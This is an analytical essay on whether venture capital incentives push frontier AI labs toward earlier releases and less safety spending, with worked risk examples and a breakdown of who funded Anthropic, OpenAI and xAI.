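# Do Venture Capital Incentives Shape the Safety Choices of Frontier AI Labs?

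## What is the claim, and what must one know to test it?

Venture capital is money that professional investors put into young private companies in return for shares. Some of it has gone to frontier AI labs, which train AI models that are among the most capable in the world. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both began with a stated mission to develop AI safely and later raised money from venture firms, technology companies and other backers. Some critics argue that this funding harms everyone else because investors who can accept many failures, as long as a few companies succeed hugely, push the labs to release models sooner and spend less on making them safe.

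Put as a chain of causes, the claim has five links:

1. Venture funds earn most of their profit from a very few large wins.
2. Their managers therefore favour more risk than a lab's founders or the public would choose.
3. They have some means of pressing that preference on the lab.
4. The lab releases models sooner or spends less on safety.
5. Serious harm becomes likelier.

Any of these can be true while the next is false. For example, a fund may favor risk but have no vote, or a lab may hurry for reasons unrelated to its shareholders. Testing the claim also requires a fairly narrow definition of "safety choices": when a lab releases or withholds a model, how long it tests the model, and how much money, staff and computing power it gives to safety work. Investors' views on AI regulation are a separate matter, though they come up constantly in the argument.

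### Who makes the claim, and who disputes it

Adekoya (2025) comes close to making the full version of the claim. This review, written for a research fellowship, concludes that four American venture firms (Sequoia Capital, Kleiner Perkins, Founders Fund and Andreessen Horowitz) often put profit ahead of safety. Adekoya admits that the conclusion is inferred from public statements and lobbying, without internal data. For example, Marc Andreessen has dismissed AI safety regulation as a "negative, risk-aversion frame", and Andreessen Horowitz helped to found a political committee that opposes restrictive AI laws. The review also reports that Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia joined a $1 billion investment in Safe Superintelligence, a lab whose declared purpose is to develop superintelligence safely. That investment counts against the simple form of the claim.

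The technology site Silicon Canals also makes the case in venture terms, arguing that Anthropic had raised over $7 billion in "venture capital" and that its investors expect returns, which in AI come from deployment, market share and speed. But the investors it names, Google and Amazon, are not venture funds, and a company that sells computing to a lab can profit from the lab's growth even if its shares never pay off. The two kinds of money are easy to confuse because they often arrive in the same deals. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, by the legal scholar Weiss, cites data showing that deals involving corporate investors supplied 89.7% of all capital going into generative AI startups in 2023, up to mid-October. That figure covers all the money in those deals, so it does not show the corporations' own share.

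Michael Dempsey, managing partner of the investment firm Compound, argued in early 2026 that there was no longer a commercial case for safety. Users went to the faster labs and disliked preachy models, he wrote in *AI Safety Has 12 Months Left* (posted as mhdempsey), so safety teams came to look like a cost. In his view, the last real constraint on the labs is their own researchers, who can threaten to leave, but that threat weakens as AI learns to do their work. Once the labs list on the stock market, "hundreds of thousands of investors are pricing lab equity instead of five". Replying to critics, Dempsey called the twelve months in the title a barometer and cited the coming listings as a key reason for it.

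Dempsey's argument differs from the venture claim and in one respect nearly reverses it. In Dempsey's account, having a handful of private investors is comparatively mild, and things get worse when the public can invest. Dempsey runs an investment firm, which is a reason to notice that the argument puts more blame on public investment than on private investors, but it hardly refutes the argument.

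On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people worried about AI risk write, the argument takes two further forms. One barely involves venture funds. Staying at the frontier takes enormous amounts of computing power, and the companies that can pay for it are mostly large technology companies. They will not invest billions in a lab that might refuse to release the result, so a lab that wants to stay at the frontier has to behave like any other profit-seeking company, whatever its charter promises. This argument doesn't depend on investors' taste for risk, because a very cautious investor who wanted a return would have the same effect.

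The other form concerns which labs get funded. *technical ai safety research plausibly increases p doom* ("p doom" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe) suggests that investors who doubt the need for safety spending may prefer more reckless labs, which put more of their money into computing that advances capabilities. Cautious labs may also turn down lucrative contracts and so look like worse investments. This can happen without any investor pressuring a lab. Selection here means a link between investors and a company's conduct that arises because investors and companies choose each other, while influence means a change in a company's conduct that its investors cause.

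The opposing view is that capital makes safety work possible. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* describes the reasoning behind Anthropic's strategy, which is that if careful labs fall behind commercially, labs that care less will set the frontier. A lab at the front can hire the best safety researchers, publish its practices, and speak to governments with some credibility. Rivals may then copy it. Weiss adds that unusual company structures meant to protect safety can scare off the capital and talent that responsible development needs. A shareholder whose profits are capped may even oppose a safety feature that an uncapped one would support, since the feature is an investment in the company's future value.

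The pro-capital view is weak where it assumes that a lab that raises more money will spend more on safety. A lab could raise ten times as much, use the money to build a larger model, and have only the same safety budget to deal with the added risks.

### How the money works

A venture fund is a pool of money that a venture firm raises from outside investors and invests in young companies. Most of the outside investors are institutions, such as pension funds and university endowments, and they commit their money for about ten years. The firm's managers choose the companies, charge a yearly fee, usually 2% of the fund, and keep a share of any profit, usually about 20%. Most startups do poorly, so the managers rely on a few very large successes to make up for the rest, a pattern investors call the power law.

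Because the fund has a ten-year life, a manager who buys shares in its fifth year needs to sell them within about five more, through a stock market listing, a takeover or a sale to another private investor. Investor horizon is the length of time an investor expects to hold its shares. Weiss cites industry figures for 2011 to 2023 in which the average time between a startup's first venture funding and its listing was roughly five to eight years.

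Venture investors usually hold preferred stock, which carries rights that ordinary shares lack. The most important financial right is the liquidation preference, which entitles the investor to a set sum, usually what it paid, before ordinary shareholders receive anything in a sale. Suppose a fund pays $100 million for a tenth of a company and no other investor has a competing claim. If the company later sells for $400 million, a tenth of the price is only $40 million, but the preference lets the fund take its $100 million first. Founders and staff mostly hold ordinary shares, so they receive money from that sale only after the fund does. If the company sells for $10 billion, the fund converts its shares into ordinary ones and takes $1 billion. If the company is worthless, the fund recovers nothing despite its preference.

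Companies raise this money in funding rounds, each at a newly negotiated price. Two other kinds of investor often take part:

- A strategic investor is a company that invests partly for business reasons, such as selling chips or cloud computing to the lab. In a survey of 79 corporate venture units that Weiss cites, only 11% ranked financial goals above strategic ones.
- A state fund, also called a sovereign wealth fund, is an investment fund that a government owns or controls. It usually has no ten-year clock, and its government may want things besides a financial return, such as a domestic AI industry.

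### How an investor could press a lab

Three channels are direct: votes, vetoes and conditions on money.

In ordinary startups, according to Weiss, the lead investor in each major round usually gets a board seat. The founders' early control gives way to an even split, and at a late stage investors may hold most of the seats. Frontier labs have departed from this pattern. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned stock market listing, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose financially disinterested trustees can elect a majority of the board. The founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and the company's strategic partners mostly hold nonvoting shares.

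Investors get vetoes through protective provisions, which let them block listed decisions without controlling the board. The lists usually cover financial matters such as paying dividends or buying back shares. Most American startups incorporate under Delaware law, which would probably let a company add product releases to the list. The absence of such a veto therefore reflects bargaining and custom.

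Weiss takes conditions on funding most seriously as a channel of investor influence. Venture investors provide money in stages, and a company that is running out of cash has to listen to whoever might fund it next. If its existing investors hold back, outsiders may read that as a warning and stay away too. An investor could use this leverage to demand an early release, and Weiss works out what would happen if the people in charge cared only about society's welfare.

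Suppose a startup's first product is worth 5 units to society without an added safety feature and 15 with it. The investor threatens to cut off all funding unless the company releases now. Closing the company is worth 0, so its well-meaning controllers release the product without the feature, and society gets 10 units less than it could have. Suppose instead that the product would do 5 units of net harm without the feature and 5 units of net good with it. The controllers then close the company, and society loses the 5 units it could have gained. The threat changes nothing only when the product is harmful even with the feature.

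So formal control by conscientious people is no guarantee. The example assumes that the investor is indifferent to harm and that the company has no other source of funding, and the second assumption fits a frontier lab badly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. But it had also committed to roughly $800 billion of computing, so it may come to depend on outside money again. Investors do attach conditions to funding at this level. OpenAI's $6.6 billion round in 2024 reportedly depended on the company changing its structure and removing a cap on investors' profits within two years. That condition concerned who gets paid and how much, and did not set a release date.

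Custom also restrains venture investors. They compete for the next promising founder, and Weiss describes them as very unlikely to sue founders and reluctant even to criticise them in public. An investor with a strong legal position may decide that using it would do too much harm to its reputation with founders.

The indirect channels work without anyone making a demand. The first is the next funding round. Executives know roughly what signs of growth future investors will want to see, and may time a release to provide them. The second is staff equity. Employees who own shares gain when the lab's value rises, and they can sometimes sell shares before a listing through a tender offer, an organised sale to investors. They may come to dislike delay for the same reasons an investor would, although they can also use their position to insist on caution. The third is board composition. Startups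 often appoint supposedly neutral directors to break ties between founders and investors, but these directors keep their seats only while both sides approve of them, and some scholars suspect that they hope for future work with the same venture firms.

### What would count as evidence

A lab that is growing fast can fund its safety work and still meet its investors' expectations, so the best evidence of investors' influence comes from times when safety would lose it money. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, quotes the political scientist Sarah Kreps saying that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposes a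 sharper test, which is whether the authority to pause a release survives a missed revenue target. If a lab kept a pause in place after missing its target, that would be much better evidence than any charter that it can put safety ahead of returns.

| Link | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Profits come from a few large wins | One or two companies account for most of a fund's gains | Gains spread fairly evenly across a fund's companies |
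| Managers favour more risk | Board minutes or messages in which investors want a faster release than the founders do | Investors urging delay to protect a stake that has already grown enormously |
| Investors can press the lab | A vote, contract term or withheld payment that touches a release or a safety budget | Shares without votes, ample cash, or a queue of other willing funders |
| The lab changes its safety choices | Testing time or safety staffing falls after a venture round, while similar labs without one hold steady | The same fall at labs with no venture money |
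| Harm becomes likelier | Serious incidents that investigators trace to shortened tests or missing safety staff | Incidents that longer testing would not have caught |

The fourth row's comparison between labs is the hardest to get right, because a difference between them could reflect selection as easily as influence.

The link from safety choices to harm is hard to test for the worst outcomes, because there are no past cases to count. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned prospective shareholders of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its own technology. An investor who reads that and still buys may be reckless, or may think Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to avoid catastrophe, and the purchase alone doesn't show which. Smaller accidents are easier to study, and they can give investors a reason to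 favour caution, because lawsuits, bad publicity and new regulation all reduce a lab's value. Investors' interests conflict most with safety when the harm would fall mainly on people outside the company or would come after the investor has sold.

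## Why might a venture investor want more risk than a lab's founders or the public?

Investors are risk-neutral when they judge a gamble only by its average outcome. Most people would instead take $1 million for certain over a coin toss for $2.2 million, because the first million matters more to them than the second. An investor with small stakes in many companies can come much closer to risk neutrality, since gains at some make up for losses at others. A founder usually has most of their wealth and years of work in one company, and has little to fall back on if it fails.

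In *Risk-Seeking Governance* (2023), the law professors Broughman and Wansley build a theory of venture capital on this difference. They argue that venture investors want more risk and have to persuade founders to take it. Earlier scholars mostly described the investors as monitors who stop founders from wasting money or gambling with it. Broughman and Wansley cite data from one large backer of venture funds, in which about 6% of investments produced about 60% of the returns. The most successful funds also had more losing investments than other funds. If a fund puts equal sums into twenty companies, loses everything on nineteen and makes sixty times its money on the last, it still triples its money.

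### How fund managers' pay rewards risk

A fund's managers have a further reason to take risks because they receive a share of its profits, known as carried interest, without bearing a matching share of its losses. Their pay therefore resembles a stock option, which gains value as the share price rises but can lose its holder no more than the price paid for it.

Suppose a $1 billion fund can follow a safe plan that returns $1.3 billion for certain, or a risky plan with an even chance of returning $2 billion or $400 million. The risky plan returns less on average, $1.2 billion. But managers who keep 20% of profits would earn $60 million from the safe plan and either $200 million or nothing from the risky one, an average of $100 million. The law firm Cooley's primer *Carried Interest in Venture Capital Funds* reports that some of the most sought-after managers keep 25% or 30%, and that many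 early-stage venture funds pay managers their share without first guaranteeing outside investors a minimum return.

The example leaves out the managers' hope of raising another fund. Buchner and Wagner (2017), in *Rewarding risk-taking or skill?*, modelled the pay of private equity managers and found that fees from the current fund alone encouraged excessive risk. Including possible fees from later funds gave skilled managers a reason to reduce risk. Metrick (2010), in *The Economics of Private Equity Funds*, studied 238 venture and buyout funds and estimated that about two-thirds of managers' expected revenue did not depend on performance. A manager who fails to raise another fund loses that steady income as well as any performance-based pay.

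But wanting to raise another fund makes a manager more cautious only if future backers reward caution. *Pay for Performance from Future Fund Flows* (Chung, Sensoy and colleagues, 2011) treats fundraising as an indirect form of performance pay, because good results now make the next fund easier to raise. If backers mainly remember a manager's one spectacular success, this indirect pay could reward risky bets too.

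Two further findings suggest that the option-like design has a weaker effect than the simple example implies. *The Trillion Dollar Bonus of Private Capital Fund Managers* covers more than 12,000 funds and puts total carried interest at 18% of investors' profits, close to the average contractual rate of 19%. If heavy losses at many funds had offset the gains at others, managers' share would probably have exceeded the contractual rate, because losses reduce the combined profit but not managers' pay. Managers also have to put some of their own money into their funds. *Fund ownership, wealth, and risk-taking* (Bienz, Thorburn and Walz, 2023) found that managers in Norway with more of their own money at stake bought less risky companies, though they used more debt to do it. Much of this evidence comes from buyout funds, which buy whole established companies, so it may understate the appetite for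 risk in venture capital.

### A worked example

Suppose a lab has to choose between releasing a model now and delaying it for more testing. These figures are invented:

- If the lab releases now, there is a 25% chance that it becomes worth $400 billion and a 75% chance that it ends up worth $20 billion. The average is $115 billion.
- If it delays, it will be worth $100 billion for certain.

For a risk-neutral investor who owns 5% of the lab, release is worth $5.75 billion on average and delay is worth $5 billion. The investor therefore prefers release, even though it will probably leave the stake worth only $1 billion.

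A founder whose whole wealth is in the lab might value each doubling of that wealth equally, which economists call logarithmic utility. Going from $100 billion to $400 billion is two doublings, while falling to $20 billion is about 2.3 halvings and is three times as likely. This founder would value the gamble the same as a lab worth about $42 billion for certain, which is less than $100 billion, so the founder delays.

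Logarithmic utility probably overstates the caution of someone who is already very rich. It implies that falling from $1 billion to $200 million is as bad as falling from $1 million to $200,000, and many billionaires would disagree. Some founders may also care more about being first, or about what they think the technology will do for the world, than about their wealth, and they could be more eager for release than any investor.

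The public has a different reason to prefer delay, because early release could harm people outside the company and the company would never pay for that harm. If early release has a 2% chance of causing $1,000 billion of such harm, the average harm is $20 billion. This reduces the value of early release to society from $115 billion to $95 billion, below the $100 billion from delay. The calculation counts the lab's value as the whole social benefit of its work. If customers gain much more from the model than they pay for it, early release could still be worthwhile.

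The founder and the public agree here only by coincidence, because the founder is protecting a fortune and not considering the harm. If delay were the greater financial risk, perhaps because a rival might take the market in the meantime, the same caution would lead the founder to release early.

Investors are members of the public too, and would suffer some of the harm. Suppose the 5% investor would bear 1% of it. If the possible harm is $1,000 billion, the investor's expected loss is $0.2 billion, less than the $0.75 billion gain from release. The investor prefers delay only when the possible harm exceeds $3,750 billion, but delay is better for society once it exceeds $750 billion. Between those two amounts, the investor wants a release that leaves society as a whole worse off on average.

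The size of this gap depends on the investor's share of the lab relative to their share of the harm. An investor who owned 5% of the lab and would bear 5% of the harm would switch at $750 billion, as society would. A large pension fund that holds a slice of almost every company in the economy might own 0.5% of the lab through its venture funds but bear 1% of the harm through its other holdings. It would then switch at $375 billion, making it more cautious than society as a whole.

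Diversification can give investors a reason to avoid risk as well as to tolerate it. Broughman and Wansley point out that the institutions behind venture funds hold many kinds of assets and keep only a small part of their money in venture capital, so the failure of one startup hardly hurts them. But these broad holdings also expose them to any accident that damages the wider economy, so in principle they should be the investors most interested in safety.

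In practice, the venture firm manages the stake, and its carried interest depends only on its own fund's profits. A pension fund's portfolio is also a poor measure of harm, because deaths or a loss of political freedom might barely affect share prices. And if early release made the rest of the economy more productive, the pension fund's other holdings would gain, which could make speed in its interest again.

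### What a liquidation preference changes

Now suppose the investor holds preferred stock instead of ordinary shares. It paid $5 billion for a 5% stake, with a $5 billion liquidation preference and the usual right to convert to ordinary shares.

| Sale price of the lab | 5% of the price | What the preferred investor receives |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| $20bn | $1bn | $5bn |
| $60bn | $3bn | $5bn |
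| $100bn | $5bn | $5bn |
| $400bn | $20bn | $20bn |

The investor receives $5 billion at any sale price between $5 billion and $100 billion. Early release is now far more attractive to the investor, because even the bad outcome pays the same $5 billion as delay. Early release pays $20 billion a quarter of the time and $5 billion otherwise, an average of $8.75 billion.

The same right can also make an investor cautious. Suppose the lab has fallen in value to $20 billion, and its managers propose a plan with an even chance of making it worth $60 billion or nothing. The plan raises the lab's expected value to $30 billion. But the preferred investor would get $5 billion from a sale now and only $2.5 billion on average from the gamble, so this investor refuses. The ordinary shareholders would do better on average with the gamble, getting $27.5 billion instead of the $15 billion they would get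 from a sale.

Both cases assume that the lab can pay the preference in full. If a lab had sold more than $20 billion of preferred stock, selling the company for $20 billion would not raise enough to repay all of it, and investors might have to share the proceeds. Preferred stock also usually converts into ordinary shares when a company lists on the stock market, which removes the protection.

Broughman and Wansley describe two lawsuits that roughly match the two halves of this example. One concerned Trados, a translation software company that had just made a record quarterly profit when its board agreed to sell it for $60 million. The preferred investors were entitled to $57.9 million before ordinary shareholders received anything. Managers took $7.8 million under a special bonus plan, the preferred investors took the remaining $52.2 million, and ordinary shareholders got nothing. The judge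 found that the venture directors had a conflict of interest, but held that the deal was fair because the ordinary shares had no realistic prospect of being worth anything. Broughman and Wansley think the investors were also tired of a company that would never be a huge success and wanted to spend their time on riskier ones.

Good Technology, which made security software for mobile devices, gambled on getting a higher price and lost. In March 2015 it received an offer of $825 million while preparing a stock market listing that its board hoped would value it at $1 billion or more. After a poor quarter, one investor director, whose fund held ordinary as well as preferred shares, urged a quick sale. Another, from a venture firm with preferred shares, said he would not agree to less than $1.5 billion. The company was running out of cash, and in September it sold for $425 million, of which ordinary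 shareholders received $40 million.

The judge saw evidence that the directors' interests had made them "more risk-seeking than a loyal fiduciary", although the case settled for $52 million before trial. The director who had held out for $1.5 billion said in his deposition that a venture investor's success depends on performance relative to other funds of the same age. That is some reason to doubt that hoping to raise another fund makes managers careful.

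### How venture firms win founders over

Investors cannot require risk-taking by contract, because nobody can specify in advance which risks a startup should take. Broughman and Wansley argue that investors and founders instead strike an unspoken bargain, in which founders pursue risky strategies and investors make the risk easier for them to bear.

Preferred stock is part of the explanation because it can lead a founder to take more risk. In one model, a startup needs $20 million and its founder can choose a safe strategy, which makes the company worth $33 million on average, or a risky one, which makes it worth $50 million on average but leaves it worthless half the time. If investors buy ordinary shares, the founder prefers the safe strategy. If investors have a right to get their $20 million back first, plus a share of what remains, the founder switches to the risky one. The safe strategy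 would now often leave the founder with nothing, so the founder has less to lose by taking the risk.

This result depends on the type of preferred stock. Broughman and Wansley acknowledge that convertible preferred stock, where an investor must choose between the preference and a share of the whole price, can sometimes discourage founders from taking risks.

Preferred stock pushes founders towards risk but doesn't compensate them for bearing it. Investors can do that by letting founders sell some of their own shares early. In the model, an offer to buy $2 million of the founder's shares if the company is doing well leaves the founder's average payout unchanged at $30 million. The deal is still worth about $2.5 million more to the founder, because some of the money no longer depends on the final outcome. Investors can also tolerate some self-dealing, help founders find a buyer or a new job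 if the company fails, and promise not to replace founders who struggle.

Investors can strike this kind of bargain without controlling the company. Broughman and Wansley cite figures showing that venture investors controlled 37.3% of startup boards after the first major funding round in 2002, but only 10.1% in 2017. They argue that investors gave up some power over founders while still encouraging them to gamble. A simpler explanation is that investors were competing harder for promising startups and had to offer founders better terms. Broughman and Wansley accept that competition mattered but doubt that it explains the whole decline, since investors could have competed by paying more for shares.

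Researchers cannot observe what investors tell founders in private, so they rely on public advice and a few well-documented cases. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a venture investor, has advised startups to release products that embarrass them, spend less on security if necessary, and "let fires burn", meaning put off risks that don't threaten the company soon. The chief executive of Zenefits, an insurance startup, recalled that when he told a director from Andreessen Horowitz he planned to hire 20 sales staff by the end of the year, the director replied that the target should be five times higher. Zenefits later came under investigation for letting unlicensed staff sell insurance.

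These examples show that some investors encourage haste, which can mean neglecting rules that protect other people. They don't show how often this happens, or whether founders without venture money behave better. Hoffman accepts that synthetic biology, where a mistake could be physically dangerous, needs tighter control of risk.

### Does an appetite for business risk extend to accidents?

An investor who likes risk wants a chance of a very large gain, which a new product in an untested market can offer. A greater chance of a serious accident offers no gain in itself, so an investor should accept it only in exchange for something else, such as an earlier release or cheaper testing. Broughman and Wansley define a risky strategy as one that makes financial returns more variable, so little of their theory applies directly to accidents. But they warn that some of the risks startups take are not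 financial, and that the harm may appear after the investors have sold or may exceed what the company can pay.

An accident could also destroy the investment. In the worked example, suppose an accident, which has a 2% chance of happening, would leave the lab worthless, whatever its value would otherwise have been. Release is then worth $5.64 billion to the investor with ordinary shares, still more than the $5 billion from delay. The chance of an accident would have to exceed 13% before this investor preferred to wait. With the liquidation preference, it would have to exceed 43%, even though the preference pays nothing if the lab is worthless. The fear of losing their investment therefore gives investors a reason to want safety, but it may be far too weak to make them as careful as the public would like.

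A venture fund that owns stakes in several AI companies might lose money on all of them if one lab's accident led to strict regulation of the whole industry. Holding many companies protects a fund much less against that kind of loss than against the failure of a single company. If the fund had $10 billion in other AI companies and expected them to lose half their value after an accident, a 2% chance of one would cost it another $0.1 billion on average. In this example, the fund would gain less from release but would still prefer it.

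Capping investors' profits, as OpenAI once did, could turn a shareholder against a safety feature, even if the cap is meant to curb investors' appetite for large gains. Weiss gives the example of two shareholders who each own half of a company worth $100 million. A proposed safety feature is equally likely to raise the company's value to $120 million, perhaps by preventing lawsuits, or to reduce it to $90 million because the feature costs more than it saves.

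The uncapped shareholder gains $2.5 million on average and supports the feature, as would a shareholder with a cap of $500 million. A shareholder with a cap of $50 million cannot share in the increase but would still bear half of any loss, so they lose $2.5 million on average. They will oppose the feature unless they care enough about the public benefit to accept that loss. A shareholder with a cap of $5 million has no financial interest either way, so even slight concern for the public would be enough for them to support it.

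Weiss's result depends on the safety feature being a gamble that pays off on average, but in the release example, safety is the certain option. If the 5% investor in that example held ordinary shares and could receive no more than $5 billion, release would be worth $2 billion on average and delay would be worth $5 billion, so the investor would want the lab to wait.

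## Who has supplied the money of the frontier labs?

The incentives of venture fund managers matter to a lab mainly if venture funds have invested heavily in it. One reply to the critics is that the labs get most of their money from technology companies and governments instead. That is true of OpenAI's largest funding round, doubtful for Anthropic, and false for some of the newest labs.

Press announcements make it hard to check who supplied the money, because they often combine cash, promises that depend on later events, and loans that can turn into shares. Some backers also pay partly in computing credit, which a lab can spend only with that backer. An investor's portion of the cash can differ greatly from its stake in the company, because early investors paid far less per share.

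Besides strategic investors, state funds and venture funds, labs raise money from hedge funds, which trade for institutions and wealthy clients, and mutual funds, which pool ordinary people's savings. These funds mostly buy listed shares, but many now also buy into large private companies in the last few years before those companies list. Labs also raise money from rich individuals, lenders, parent companies and, after listing, the public.

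### Anthropic

Anthropic's first backers were mostly rich individuals. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round that Anthropic (2021) announced in May 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, also invested. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the next round, when Anthropic had about 40 staff. Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried had all funded work on AI risk, which suggests that they cared about more than a huge return.

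FTX collapsed in November 2022. In 2024, its bankruptcy estate sold a roughly 8% stake in Anthropic for a reported $884 million, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, by the share-trading platform Augment. The largest buyer was a company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund. Anthropic received none of the money from the sale.

Venture firms took the lead in 2023, when Spark Capital headed a round that Anthropic said also included Google and Salesforce's investment arm. The table lists Anthropic's main fundraisings since 2021, based on its announcements and KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*.

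| Date | Amount | Valuation | Leading investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 (Series A) | $124m | Undisclosed | Jaan Tallinn |
| 2022 (Series B) | $580m | Undisclosed | Sam Bankman-Fried |
| May 2023 (Series C) | $450m | Undisclosed | Spark Capital (venture) |
| March 2025 (Series E) | $3.5bn | $61.5bn | Lightspeed (venture) |
| September 2025 (Series F) | $13bn | $183bn | ICONIQ (venture), Fidelity (mutual funds), Lightspeed |
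| February 2026 (Series G) | $30bn | $380bn | GIC (state), Coatue (hedge fund) |
| May 2026 (Series H) | $65bn | $965bn | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Sequoia |
| November 2026 (listing) | $91.6bn | About $1.5tn | Public buyers |
| November 2026 (private sale beside the listing) | $26bn | About $1.5tn | Seven chip and cloud companies |

Anthropic's later rounds drew many kinds of investors. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic raises $30 billion, pushing valuation to $380 billion*, GIC, a Singaporean state fund, led the February 2026 round with Coatue, and the other leaders included the venture firm Founders Fund and MGX, a state-backed fund in Abu Dhabi. In May, Anthropic (2026) announced a $65 billion round, which included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already promised, $5 billion of it from Amazon. The other investors included T. Rowe Price, a mutual fund manager; Jane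 Street, a trading firm; Temasek, another Singaporean state fund; and three makers of memory chips.

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. The listing raised $93.5 billion, according to Anthropic (2026), of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to selling shareholders. Early reports gave a total of $81.3 billion because the banks running the listing had not yet used their option to buy more shares. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares at the offering price.

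Amazon's investment in Anthropic shows why cash and ownership should be counted separately. Amazon put in $8 billion between 2023 and 2025 through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares, and paid $10 billion for preferred stock in 2026 (财联社, *Anthropic创纪录IPO*, 2026). *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives their final stakes as 14.6% and 13.4%, slightly below the 14.7% and 13.7% projected in a preliminary filing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). Amazon would own 23.6% if it could convert all its notes, but a cap on its stake prevents this.

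Amazon and Google have also promised more money than they have paid. Amazon has promised up to $33 billion and had paid about $18 billion by the listing. Google had promised up to $40 billion, and had paid about $23 billion before the listing and about $10 billion during it. Together, the two companies had promised up to $73 billion and paid about $51 billion.

The next table estimates who paid what. The total is the $141 billion that Anthropic had raised before the listing, by Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, plus the money from November. The figures for Amazon and Google come from Lichtenberg, and GIC's come from Le Fil IA's *Comment Notable Capital, GIC et Baillie Gifford ont massivement misé sur Anthropic* (2026). The last row is the remainder.

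| Source | Paid to Anthropic | Stake after the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $18bn | 14.6% |
| Google | $33bn | 13.4% |
| The six other companies in the private sale | $16bn | About 1.4% from these shares |
| GIC | Over $4.5bn | About 1% |
| Public buyers in the listing | $91.6bn | About 8% |
| All other investors before the listing | About $95bn | No full breakdown |

Before the listing, Amazon, Google and GIC had supplied about 32% of the cash. Microsoft and Nvidia had promised up to $15 billion between them in November 2025, and full payment would have raised the strategic and state share to about 43%. Large undisclosed sums from MGX, Temasek and the chipmakers could then have brought it to half. After the listing, a share that high became much less likely. Known strategic and state money was then about 28% of the total, or 33% with the full $15 billion, and other such investors would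 have to have supplied more than $40 billion for the share to reach half.

So most of Anthropic's money probably did not come from strategic investors or states. It may not have come from venture funds either, because the $95 billion in the last row also includes money from hedge funds, mutual funds and individuals. *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic has more than 400 venture investors, none of which owns more than 5%. Shortly before the listing, the Chinese financial site 金融界 put the main venture firms' combined stakes at more than $100 billion, at an expected valuation of $1.4 trillion, in *Anthropic上市在即，多家风投账面回报超10倍！* (2026). That is a little over 7% of the company, about half of Amazon's stake.

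Some of the biggest owners supplied little cash. Anthropic's seven founders together hold about an eighth of its shares. Its staff held options and other equity worth close to $250 billion at the listing price, according to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*.

Money also flows from Anthropic to its strategic investors. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036. The total is about four and a half times what the two companies have invested. Google and Amazon will have to spend much of that money on chips, power and buildings, but they can still treat investing in Anthropic partly as a way to win a customer.

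### OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit funded by donations. In 2019 it set up a company to take investment, and in October 2025 it reorganised that company as a public benefit corporation. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%, leaving 47% for staff and all other investors. The Foundation had supplied only a tiny part of the money, so its stake reflects its control of the old structure.

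By the end of September 2025, Microsoft had paid OpenAI $11.6 billion of the $13 billion it had promised, according to Microsoft's accounts. Part of this was reportedly credit for Microsoft's cloud computing.

In March 2026 OpenAI closed a much larger round of $122 billion, which valued the company at $852 billion (Fortune, 2026). Amazon promised $50 billion, Nvidia $30 billion and SoftBank, a Japanese technology holding company, $30 billion. Amazon and Nvidia account for about two-thirds of the round. SoftBank is harder to classify, because it invests for profit but also has chip and data centre businesses that stand to gain from OpenAI's growth. Counting it as strategic raises strategic investors' share to 90%. Venture firms such as Andreessen Horowitz shared the remaining $12 billion with state-backed, hedge and mutual funds.

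These figures are also pledged amounts. Amazon was to pay $15 billion at first and the other $35 billion only if OpenAI met certain conditions. If every investor pays in full, the new shares amount to about 14% of the company, and the Foundation's stake falls from 26% to roughly 22% unless it receives more shares.

OpenAI filed a confidential draft prospectus on June 8, 2026, a week after Anthropic did, according to *Anthropic*, an analysis by Rolfes (2026) for the data firm PitchBook. A confidential filing lets the regulator begin its review without committing the company to listing.

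### xAI and SpaceX

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 and merged it into SpaceX, his rocket company, in February 2026. The merger valued xAI at about $250 billion, a fifth of the combined company's value. Rolfes puts xAI's yearly revenue at $3.2 billion, or 0.07 times the equity it had raised, which implies that investors had put in about $46 billion.

Gulf state funds have been prominent investors in the frontier labs. The Qatar Investment Authority and MGX both joined the $20 billion round that xAI announced in January 2026, alongside Nvidia, the network equipment maker Cisco, Fidelity and the investment firm Valor Equity Partners. xAI did not disclose how much each invested, so the combined share from the state funds and the strategic investors, Nvidia and Cisco, could be well above or below half.

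The merger has since made the question less important. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026, more than investors had ever put into xAI, although SpaceX also has to pay for rockets and satellites. It can also borrow. In October, KSL reported a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to finance AI chips.

SpaceX also receives money from Anthropic, a rival lab, which has agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029. Either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. The payments come to $15 billion a year, nearly five times xAI's own revenue.

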